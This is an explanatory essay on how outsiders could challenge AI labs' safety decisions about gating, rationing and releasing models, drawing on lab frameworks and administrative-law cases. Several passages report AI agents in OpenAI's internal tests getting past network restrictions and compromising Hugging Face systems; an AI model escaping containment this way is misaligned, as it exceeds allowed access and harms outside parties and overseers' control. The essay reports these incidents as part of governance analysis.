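# How outsiders can challenge AI labs' continuing safety decisions

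## The decisions at issue and who makes them now

AI labs are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of their models can now find and exploit flaws in well-defended software, and the labs worry that models could also help people make biological weapons. The labs therefore have to keep deciding which models the public may use, who may use the restricted ones, and how much protection a model needs before release. They mostly make these decisions alone, so a hospital security team that gets no reply to its request for a restricted model usually has nowhere else to take it. A citizen who thinks a lab released a model too early is usually in the same position.

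Contestability is the ability of someone outside a decision to challenge it and receive an answer that could change it. How contestable a lab's decision is depends a good deal on what kind of decision it is and who inside the company has final authority over it.

### Gating, rationing and release

Gating means withholding a model or capability from general use because of the harm it could do. Anthropic announced a broad use of gating on November 30, 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic also announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model (the first phase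 of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to give it time to secure the model's weights against theft and to work on alignment, meaning how well the model keeps to its users' intentions and to human values. CEO Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic could extend the pause if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. So the company set the condition for going ahead and will also judge whether it has been met. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

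Rationing means choosing who gets access to a gated model or capability, and how much. The best-known case of 2026 is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview.

A release decision is the decision to deploy a model, inside the company or to the public, with given safeguards. OpenAI made a hard one in September 2026 about its model Astra. The company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model, given suitable tools and access, could discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them with no step-by-step human help. Astra was the first model OpenAI put in its highest class for cybersecurity risk, and the company deployed it with stronger safeguards.

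OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own alignment tests and monitoring. A lab can use a model to build its successor long before the public hears of it, so outsiders may not know there is a release to challenge. Anthropic's November announcement included a small limit on this use. Lotz reported that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

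### The documents behind the decisions

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Labs first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but some laws now require large developers to publish one. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document to cover its legal duties, and described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

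Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are specified levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards or review. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. A model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment if it reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical.

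Anthropic defines its thresholds at greater length. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, can plausibly attribute much of the doubling to automation, and thinks even greater acceleration is likely if the trend continues. Doubling means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would then mean about 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

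A risk report is a lab's periodic written assessment of the risks its models pose and whether the benefits justify them. It can conclude that the risks are high. Anthropic commits to producing one every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes notes on unreleased models and describes the review that comes before internal deployment.

### Who has the last word

Under section 3.4 of Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that follow from it. Company experts first assess the risks and draft the risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually get a chance to comment. The CEO and the officer receive the draft and the comments before they decide. The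 board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, receive the decision afterwards.

There is one exception. Sometimes the case for going ahead leans on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models look less dangerous once one allows for the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Who decides whether it plays a major role? The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of making judgment calls on how to interpret it, so presumably the officer whose decision would go up for approval also decides whether it has to. (The board sees the report either way and could object.)

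The CEO and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Staff can report breaches, anonymously if they choose. Outside reviewers take part under certain conditions and can publish their disagreements, but the CEO and the officer still make the decision. Section 3.4 does not require them to answer a member of the public who thinks they decided wrongly.

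Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had got into external systems during internal cyber tests and that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

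Two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework. At the end of September, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify the practice. So for some weeks at least, OpenAI was applying one set of rules while it drafted another. That may well have been sensible, since it had written the old rules before it had anything like Astra, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell which standard a given decision should have met.

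Who does OpenAI's risk assessments has been disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, and The Next Web followed with *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. By either account, the assessors answer to someone inside the company.

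Google DeepMind names its decision-makers less precisely. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached one of its "critical capability levels" can be made generally available only after the appropriate corporate governance function finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version had listed some internal councils as examples, including the company's AGI Safety Council. Under Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), senior decision-makers made the final classification of a model's risk, with advice from researchers inside and outside the company. Meta's stated reason was that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to produce definitive numbers.

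Most of the people who make the final safety decisions at these companies are also responsible for the business. At Anthropic, they have also answered to public shareholders since the company went public in November 2026. Safety and business interests need not conflict. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after news of the pause.

### Why thresholds did not settle the matter

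Who decides would matter less if a lab could measure its model, compare the result with a published threshold and do what its framework required, because anyone with the result could check the decision. Meta doubted from the start that thresholds could work this way. Anthropic reached much the same view after trying the approach for two and a half years.

In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that fixed capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its main example is biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the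 time they finish. The company had put stricter safeguards in place in May 2025 as a precaution.

Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for automated research. In a February 10, 2026 note on its policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling out a crossing required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with another. In April the company clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it revised the definition again to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress only holds steady. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

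Anthropic released Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. It required a set of safeguards for each step up in capability. Version 3.0 kept the safeguards already in place, but for future capabilities it dropped the lists of controls and asked developers to make "a strong argument" that specified kinds of catastrophe would not become significantly more likely. It also moved the most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

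Anthropic had other reasons besides measurement. Governments had moved slowly, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to set off the wider action the company had hoped for. Some safeguards were beyond any single firm, and the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". If one lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers might set the pace. Another reason, which Williams and Freund take from the company's case for the change, is that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly measures or a pause. This problem will arise wherever a lab writes and applies its own rules.

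The two GovAI researchers disliked the new version at first. They argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that a frank risk report will not. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The new transparency measures rely mostly on self-reporting, with Anthropic setting its own goals, judging its own progress and deciding what to redact. The researchers would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a requirement that the board sign off before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level.

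They liked it more after reading it closely. The old commitment had always had an escape clause, and they had doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it wouldn't, they thought it was better to admit that than to keep a promise it would later have to argue its way out of. One could accept that the change was honest and still think outsiders lost something.

 

A lab's safety argument is harder to challenge than a list of required controls. A critic could point to a missing control, but to dispute an argument they have to show that the reasoning is weak, usually without the evidence behind it. Anthropic itself warns that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

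The November pause fits this pattern. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, and Amodei presented the pause as voluntary, so outsiders who wanted one had no rule to cite. Nolan reported that more than a hundred protesters had gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its market debut to call for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

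### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could do great damage with such a tool, but defenders could use it to fix the flaws first, so Anthropic gave defenders access.

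Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic extended access to more than forty others. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so it was deciding how much use to subsidise as well as who got access.

The lab published little about its selection criteria. The announcement described the further organisations as ones that build or maintain critical software, and it pointed maintainers of open-source software to an existing programme they could apply through. That description fits a great many organisations. It does not explain why one bank was a launch partner and others were not, or what priority a smaller country's cybersecurity agency had, so those left out had no published test for checking whether they qualified.

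### Who is entitled to choose

Critics of this arrangement object that no private company has the legitimacy to make such choices, however careful it is. Even a respectable principle would be hard for a lab to apply. Suppose it rations access so as to strengthen democracies. It must then decide which states are democratic enough, and what to do about an ally that is sliding towards authoritarian rule. Where two factions both claim to be a country's government, it must pick one or leave both undefended. Powerful autocracies will demand whatever their smaller neighbours received. Political scientists have argued for decades over how to measure democracy, and the lab would have to do it by the launch date.

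A more modest principle, such as serving credible defenders first, eventually runs into the same problem. An American company is likely to choose the firms that run infrastructure its American customers use, while a citizen of a middle-sized country might name their own government's cybersecurity agency. Both answers are reasonable, so choosing between them is a political decision. Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses and check for harm their activities could do. This gives a lab a duty to choose carefully, but doesn't make it the right body to choose.

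The first argument for the lab acting anyway is that somebody has to. When Mythos Preview finished training, no public body was responsible for deciding who should have access to it. Releasing it to everyone would have helped attackers, and withholding it from everyone would have left the flaws unpatched while rival labs approached the same capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues more generally that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build it, so a careful developer at the frontier can reduce them, both directly and by setting an example that competitors feel pressure to match. Amodei admits to a tension, since a lab that stays ahead to set the example also speeds up the field.

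This argument is persuasive for gating, because a lab that holds a model back from everyone treats outsiders alike, can reverse its decision later, and at first may be the only party that knows what the model can do. It is much less persuasive for rationing once the first emergency has passed. Urgency can justify a hurried first list of recipients, but not the company still choosing them months later without published criteria or anyone to hear a complaint.

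Anthropic concedes much of the critics' point about release decisions. It writes in its July 2026 policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Anthropic makes no similar proposal for rationing in the policy. It mentions access controls for "trusted users" but does not define who counts as one.

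## What makes a decision contestable

To challenge a decision, people need notice that it has been made, the reasons for it, and standing, which is the right to object. They also need a forum, meaning someone other than the original decision-maker to hear the objection. That person needs a standard of review, which sets how far to defer to the original decision, and the power to grant a remedy if the objection succeeds.

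Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a longer list of requirements: channels of challenge that people can actually use, review by a forum they recognise as impartial, and remedies that fix what went wrong. This list suits AI labs better because their decisions fail at different points, and one missing element can defeat a challenge.

### The six elements

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with restrictions in several areas. When a request triggered the cybersecurity or biology restrictions, the user saw a notice and got an answer from a less powerful model. For requests about cutting-edge AI development, Fortune (2026) reported that the model would give a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. A researcher who received such an answer might well have concluded that Fable was bad at the task, and would then have had no reason to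 challenge the restriction.

Critics found the practice in the model's system card, the technical report a lab publishes with a new model, where Anthropic had disclosed it. Two days after the release, the company agreed to tell users when it refused or downgraded their requests, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the company's admission: "We made the wrong tradeoff".

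A decision can also be visible but unexplained. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues that the board failed to give staff and investors clear, specific and persuasive reasons, which made the decision look arbitrary. Staff threatened to resign, investors applied pressure, Altman came back and most of the board left. The board may have had good reasons, but people outside it could not test them and could only take sides.

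The same episode shows why a standard of review matters. The law firm WilmerHale later examined the dismissal. By OpenAI's summary of March 2024, it found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but also that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. A reviewer who asks only whether the board stayed within its powers would uphold the dismissal, while one who decides the matter afresh might reverse it. Unless everyone knows beforehand which question the reviewer will answer, both sides can claim to have won. (Courts have detailed doctrines for this.)

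Standing determines whether anyone is obliged to hear a challenge. Richard Lloyd, a British consumer campaigner, tried to sue Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users over the alleged tracking of their browsing. The UK Supreme Court stopped the claim in 2021 because compensation would depend on the damage each person had suffered. Few people would go to court alone for the small sum each might recover, so the ruling left most of them with no practical way to pursue their complaint.

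In 2023, Reddit's volunteer moderators had nowhere to challenge the company's new charges for software that used its data except with the company itself. They knew about the charges and had an obvious stake in them. Many made their communities private in protest, and Cohen and Suzor recount that Reddit removed protesting moderators from their roles.

A remedy has to address the source of a mistake, though it doesn't have to be a reversal. It could be a written answer, a fresh assessment or a corrected rule. People who challenged Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments, won their cases but changed very little. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found that debts calculated in this way had no legal basis. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government went on claiming money from others until 2019. *Who Can Say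 No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about records that name the person behind a decision. Such records make people explain themselves, but the paper calls the name "decoration" if the record can't change anything.

### What contestability is not

A decision can be transparent without being contestable. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its study of how American states govern their own use of AI. An instrument has "procedural visibility" if it informs the state which AI systems it runs, who is responsible for them and how officials reviewed them. It has "public contestability" if it lets the people affected find out that AI played a part in a decision, dispute the outcome and get mistakes corrected. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but in a document that disclaims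 any enforceable right. An official who forgets the notice has therefore failed the agency, but the person who should have received it cannot enforce the directive. Most of the promises in a lab's safety framework have the same weakness, because the lab owes them to nobody in particular.

Consultation usually comes before a decision, and the organisation that runs it usually chooses the questions. In 2023 Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. The participants gained some influence over the rules, but no way to argue later that a particular release had broken them. Cohen and Suzor add that companies can leave awkward subjects off the agenda, intentionally or not.

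An audit can go much deeper than any outsider's complaint. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep, secure access to non-public information. But an auditor works through an agreed set of questions. A member of the public usually can't make the auditor add one, and the auditor usually can't make the company act on the answer.

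Whistleblowers are insiders who disclose evidence, often at some risk to themselves. A disclosure can make a challenge possible, as it did when a whistleblower prompted the first press coverage of robodebt, but it does not oblige anyone to reply.

Legal scholars have also written extensively about contesting decisions that AI systems make about people, such as refusals of loans or university places. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that the United States should give individuals a right to challenge such decisions, modelled on due process (the fair procedure a government must follow before it takes something from people). European Union data protection law already includes such a right. A lab's decision to withhold a model differs in that people make it about an AI system, and it may affect millions of people without naming any of them.

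Kaminski and Urban describe four archetypes of the right to contest, which vary along two axes. One axis runs from rules to standards. American law on credit card billing errors is close to a rule, with fixed deadlines for the customer's complaint and the card issuer's reply, whereas the European right to contest an automated decision leaves most of the procedure open. The other axis runs from rights that mainly guarantee a procedure to rights that also settle what the challenger can win. A lab that let refused applicants appeal but published no criteria for access would be offering a mainly procedural right, because applicants would get a hearing but have no way to show that they should have been given access.

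### Too strict and too risky

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that drew opposing complaints. It was the first model the company had classed as High for cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, and said it was taking precautions because it could not rule that out.

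The precautions included automated monitors for suspicious activity, which OpenAI acknowledged might get in the way of developers and security professionals while it adjusted them. They evidently did, since one user complained in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum, that OpenAI was taking away people's access because of false cybersecurity alarms. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release had broken California's AI safety law. OpenAI was therefore accused in the same month of being both too strict and not careful enough with the same model.

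The locked-out user has the easier case to make. They can name an account, a date and the work they could not do, and the obvious remedy is to restore their access. A reviewer could decide the case without reopening the company's whole policy, but the outcome would depend heavily on the standard of review. The reviewer might have to answer that nobody knew whether the model really was dangerous enough for the High class, but would probably find that OpenAI had acted reasonably in treating it that way.

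Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raises everyone's chance of dying in a given year by one in a million, in a country of 300 million people. The expected toll is 300 deaths, yet no individual could show a loss, because each person's added risk is tiny and nobody knows in advance who will die. An ordinary appeal is based on what the decision did to the person appealing, so it can't address this complaint. Gaikwad and colleagues note that diffuse harms rarely produce organised parties. Cohen and Suzor find that most existing procedures for challenging AI systems centre on individual complaints, and that courts in some countries require a concrete injury to hear a case. California's law doesn't help the Midas Project much either, since only the state's attorney general can sue under it.

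If a lab lets only refused users appeal, its reviewers will hear many arguments for loosening the restrictions and hardly any for tightening them. Even if they decided every case fairly, the lab's policy would still drift towards permissiveness, because appeals would correct excessive caution but not excessive risk-taking.

Cohen and Suzor propose letting groups contest decisions on the public's behalf, and they set three conditions. First, people must be able to organise, which takes money, expertise and formal routes into the company's decisions. Those routes should not be by invitation only, though objective criteria would keep out people acting in bad faith. Second, power must be divided so that several people or bodies can check one another. In their example from the drug industry, a production manager who wants to overrule adverse findings from quality control needs the chief executive's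 signature. Third, the people who do the checking need protection from dismissal. Google dismantled its AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and most of the board that advised the police-equipment maker Axon resigned when the company did not consult it about drones armed with tasers.

The last condition is information that the lab does not control, which might come from public incident reports or something like freedom-of-information requests. Without it, even a well-organised group can rely only on what the lab has chosen to publish.

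Giving more people standing to challenge decisions would not be enough without limits that a court or tribunal could apply. Cohen and Suzor make this point about AI generally, and it is especially relevant to Anthropic now that its policy calls for arguments about future models instead of listing safeguards.

### The argument for contestability

The case for labs accepting outside challenges rests on four premises: their decisions seriously affect outsiders; the people who make those decisions have conflicts of interest and blind spots; markets and existing law do not correct the resulting mistakes; and challenges improve the decisions, or at least their legitimacy, without unacceptable drawbacks.

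Outsiders have a stronger claim to a hearing on a lab's decision when they can't avoid its effects by declining to be customers. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had decided how to contain the agents, and Hugging Face bore part of the damage. Outsiders are owed a hearing on decisions with effects of that kind, but this doesn't extend to every decision that affects them. A drug company can shelve a promising compound, and a bank can close the only branch in town, without owing anyone a hearing. A lab that declines to sell its model is arguably doing the same, since nobody has a right to another company's product. That seems a fair objection to a general right of appeal against every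 refusal, and Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to the same publics or to the same degree.

A defender of the labs could still argue that managers should decide alone. The managers know the model better than anyone and can see the confidential evidence. They answer to a board, and perhaps to a court if things go badly. Outsiders have their own interests, and a competitor might challenge a release just to delay it. A small group can also act fast, as Cohen and Suzor acknowledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that leaving the final decision to company leaders may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain, though doing so limits what outsiders can verify.

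This is a serious argument, but it treats expertise and impartiality as the same thing. Someone who knows a model well may still care about its sales, and answering to shareholders does not make a manager accountable to the people who bear the risk. Cohen and Suzor use Uber as a cautionary example. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick held super-voting shares and controlled three board seats. The company grew very quickly and went through repeated scandals until a crisis in 2017 led the board to dilute his control.

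Experts also miss things. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider who saw none of the evidence would hardly have done better, so the episode supports giving challengers access rather than relying on public criticism from people without it. Contestability leaves the first decision with the managers, who can still act quickly if they have to, provided they can defend the decision afterwards and undo it if it proves wrong.

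Recent evidence supports the objection to the third premise. Anthropic reversed its policy on Fable 5 within two days because people complained, without any appeals procedure, and its shares rose after it announced the November pause. So customers can correct a lab, and investors may sometimes reward caution. But the people who objected to the Fable policy included AI developers, who are good customers and have large audiences, and Cohen and Suzor report that technology companies listen more to groups that bring in revenue. A customer who finds a model too strict can switch to a rival, but someone whose bank account an attacker might empty with the model's help can't put that kind of pressure on the lab. Competition may even make matters worse, because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, each lab can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them may go faster than any of them thinks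 wise.

Existing law fills part of the gap. Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, which makes the premise weaker than it was a few years ago. Still, a user's contract with a technology company usually gives them few rights, and somebody who sues over a novel harm may struggle to prove who caused it. Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how this could happen in American AI policy. Seventeen interviews can show how such capture might work, though not how much of it there is. (A panel that reviewed labs' decisions could fall under their influence in the same way.)

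The last of the four claims, that challenges do some good without imposing too great a burden, is the least certain, but there are reasons to believe it. Robodebt supports the observation in Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* that a dispute over one decision can uncover an error in the whole system. Abiri's argument is about legitimacy, a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it use it rightfully. A lab could make excellent decisions and still lack legitimacy. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research suggests that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions if they have had a say and received an explanation they can follow.

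Procedure may also make bad decisions more acceptable. Abiri also cites Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that orderly legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate to respondents in China, even when the policy was online censorship. Gaikwad and colleagues see a similar risk in American states, where AI inventories and public plans may build trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge the systems they list. A lab could likewise earn goodwill from an appeals page even if appeals never changed its decisions. One useful check, suggested by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge. A low number might only mean that the lab decided well the first time, so it would also need to publish its reasons for rejecting challenges.

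Challenges also take up staff time, and they can cause delay or expose confidential information. Less obviously, they can make people defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A lab that took the blame for every release that went wrong might withhold far too much, including tools that defenders need. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose judging a decision by the evidence and warnings available when the lab made it, not by how it turned out.

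Even with that protection, the burden of a challenge depends on what the challenger wants. Writing an explanation to a hospital that the lab has turned away might take a few hours. If the lab has to hold back a finished model for months while a panel deliberates, it could lose its lead, and the hospital could go without a tool it needs.

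## Reasons and deference in administrative law

When an American agency sets a safety standard for cars or licenses a nuclear plant, the court that hears a challenge usually knows much less about the subject than the agency's staff. The court can't sensibly redo their work, but a challenge would be pointless if it accepted everything the agency said. Administrative law, which governs how public agencies use their powers, therefore leaves the decision to the agency but requires it to give its reasons.

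These duties bind government agencies and apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and other private labs only by analogy. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main American statute on the subject, lets courts review the action of "each authority of the Government of the United States", which doesn't include companies, though some other laws do bind them. The analogy is still useful because a lab's release decision, like an agency's safety rule, is an expert judgment on incomplete evidence that a less expert reviewer could easily make worse.

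### The arbitrary-or-capricious test

Under the Act, a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case on this standard is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered car makers to phase in passive restraints, which protect people who don't buckle up. Makers could choose airbags or automatic seatbelts, and the department's safety agency expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981 the makers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. The agency concluded that it could no longer count on the rule to get more people restrained, and that imposing about $1 billion in costs for such an uncertain benefit was unreasonable. It cancelled the rule, and insurers sued.

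The Supreme Court listed four grounds on which a decision would normally be arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
- The decision is so implausible that neither a difference in view nor expertise could account for it.

The cancellation failed mainly on the second ground. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but it had not written one sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. But they split five to four, on the same test and record, over whether the agency had also dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since a driver has to fasten an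 ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues found the agency's explanation adequate, though "by no means a model". Pierce (2026) quotes Rehnquist's argument that a change of administration is a reasonable basis for reassessing a rule's costs and benefits.

The justices sent the matter back to the agency to reconsider, without ordering anyone to fit airbags. According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a standard that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986.

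The ruling also dealt with uncertainty, which labs usually face when they make safety decisions. An agency may cancel a rule because it seriously doubts that the rule will work, but it can't just cite "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what evidence there is and how that evidence led to its choice, and it should generally also explain why it is acting before looking for more. By this standard, a lab with ambiguous test results could reasonably decide either way, but it could not publish those results and announce the release without explaining how the results led to that decision.

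An agency that abandons an existing policy must give a fuller explanation than one that never acted. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its lists of required controls for future models would probably meet that standard, since the company gave several reasons, including some that were against its interest to admit. A challenger would do better to ask whether the company had considered narrower options, such as keeping the lists for the capabilities it understood best. The Supreme Court made a similar argument in State Farm (1983), when it faulted a regulator for dropping its passive-restraint rule without considering a requirement for airbags alone.

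Courts do not defer to agencies on what a statute authorises. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges must decide this for themselves before they ask whether the agency acted reasonably within the statute. A lab has no such statute, so its safety framework would have to serve as one. Anthropic's policy leaves its interpretation to the company's own Responsible Scaling Officer. A reviewer who followed the courts would interpret the policy independently and defer, if at all, only on the evidence. Even then, the lab could amend the framework if it disliked the reviewer's interpretation, whereas an agency cannot amend its statute.

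### Reasons given at the time

American courts refuse to consider reasons for an agency's decision that lawyers find only afterwards, however respectable those reasons are. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganise it. The SEC conceded that they had been honest and had paid a fair price, but it still refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company as other holders could. It thought that earlier court decisions forbade managers to trade while a reorganisation was being considered.

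The justices read those decisions differently. The SEC's lawyers then argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified the order anyway. That experience might well have justified it, but the SEC had not relied on it when making the order, so the order could not stand. Kevin Stack points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that courts are more lenient with other institutions. They regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court can affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

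The managers gained very little from winning, only a better explanation of the same result. According to the appeals court in *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the SEC took no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in 1945. The appeals court set the order aside again, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1947, and the SEC prevailed.

A rule like this would still matter for a lab, because different reasons can require different approvals. Suppose Anthropic released a model on the ground that its safeguards were adequate, and a critic then showed that they weren't. The company might reply that the marginal risk was low because rival models already posed the same danger. That argument needs the approval of the board and the Trust if it plays a major role in the decision. If the company could switch arguments after the release, it could avoid getting that approval.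 Under the *Chenery* rule, it would have to make a new decision, with the board's consent.

A reviewer needs records from the time of a decision to hold the decision-maker to its original reasons. The Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) concerned a plan to run a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis, taking 26 of its 342 acres. Federal law allowed this only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary of Transportation approved the route without stating why he thought there was none. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government submitted affidavits written for the lawsuit.

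The Supreme Court held that the affidavits were not enough. The lower court had to examine the full record that the Secretary had when he decided, and if the record did not reveal his reasoning, it could make officials testify. Courts prefer not to question officials about their thinking, so an agency that writes down its reasons at the time also protects its staff from having to testify. The Supreme Court described this review as "thorough, probing" and "in-depth", but said that a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's. The government never built the highway through the park.

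Anthropic's draft risk reports and the internal comments on them are already something like a record. A reviewer who could see those documents would know whether anyone had raised the critic's point and how the company had answered. But an outsider has no right to ask for them, and much of what they contain could help an attacker.

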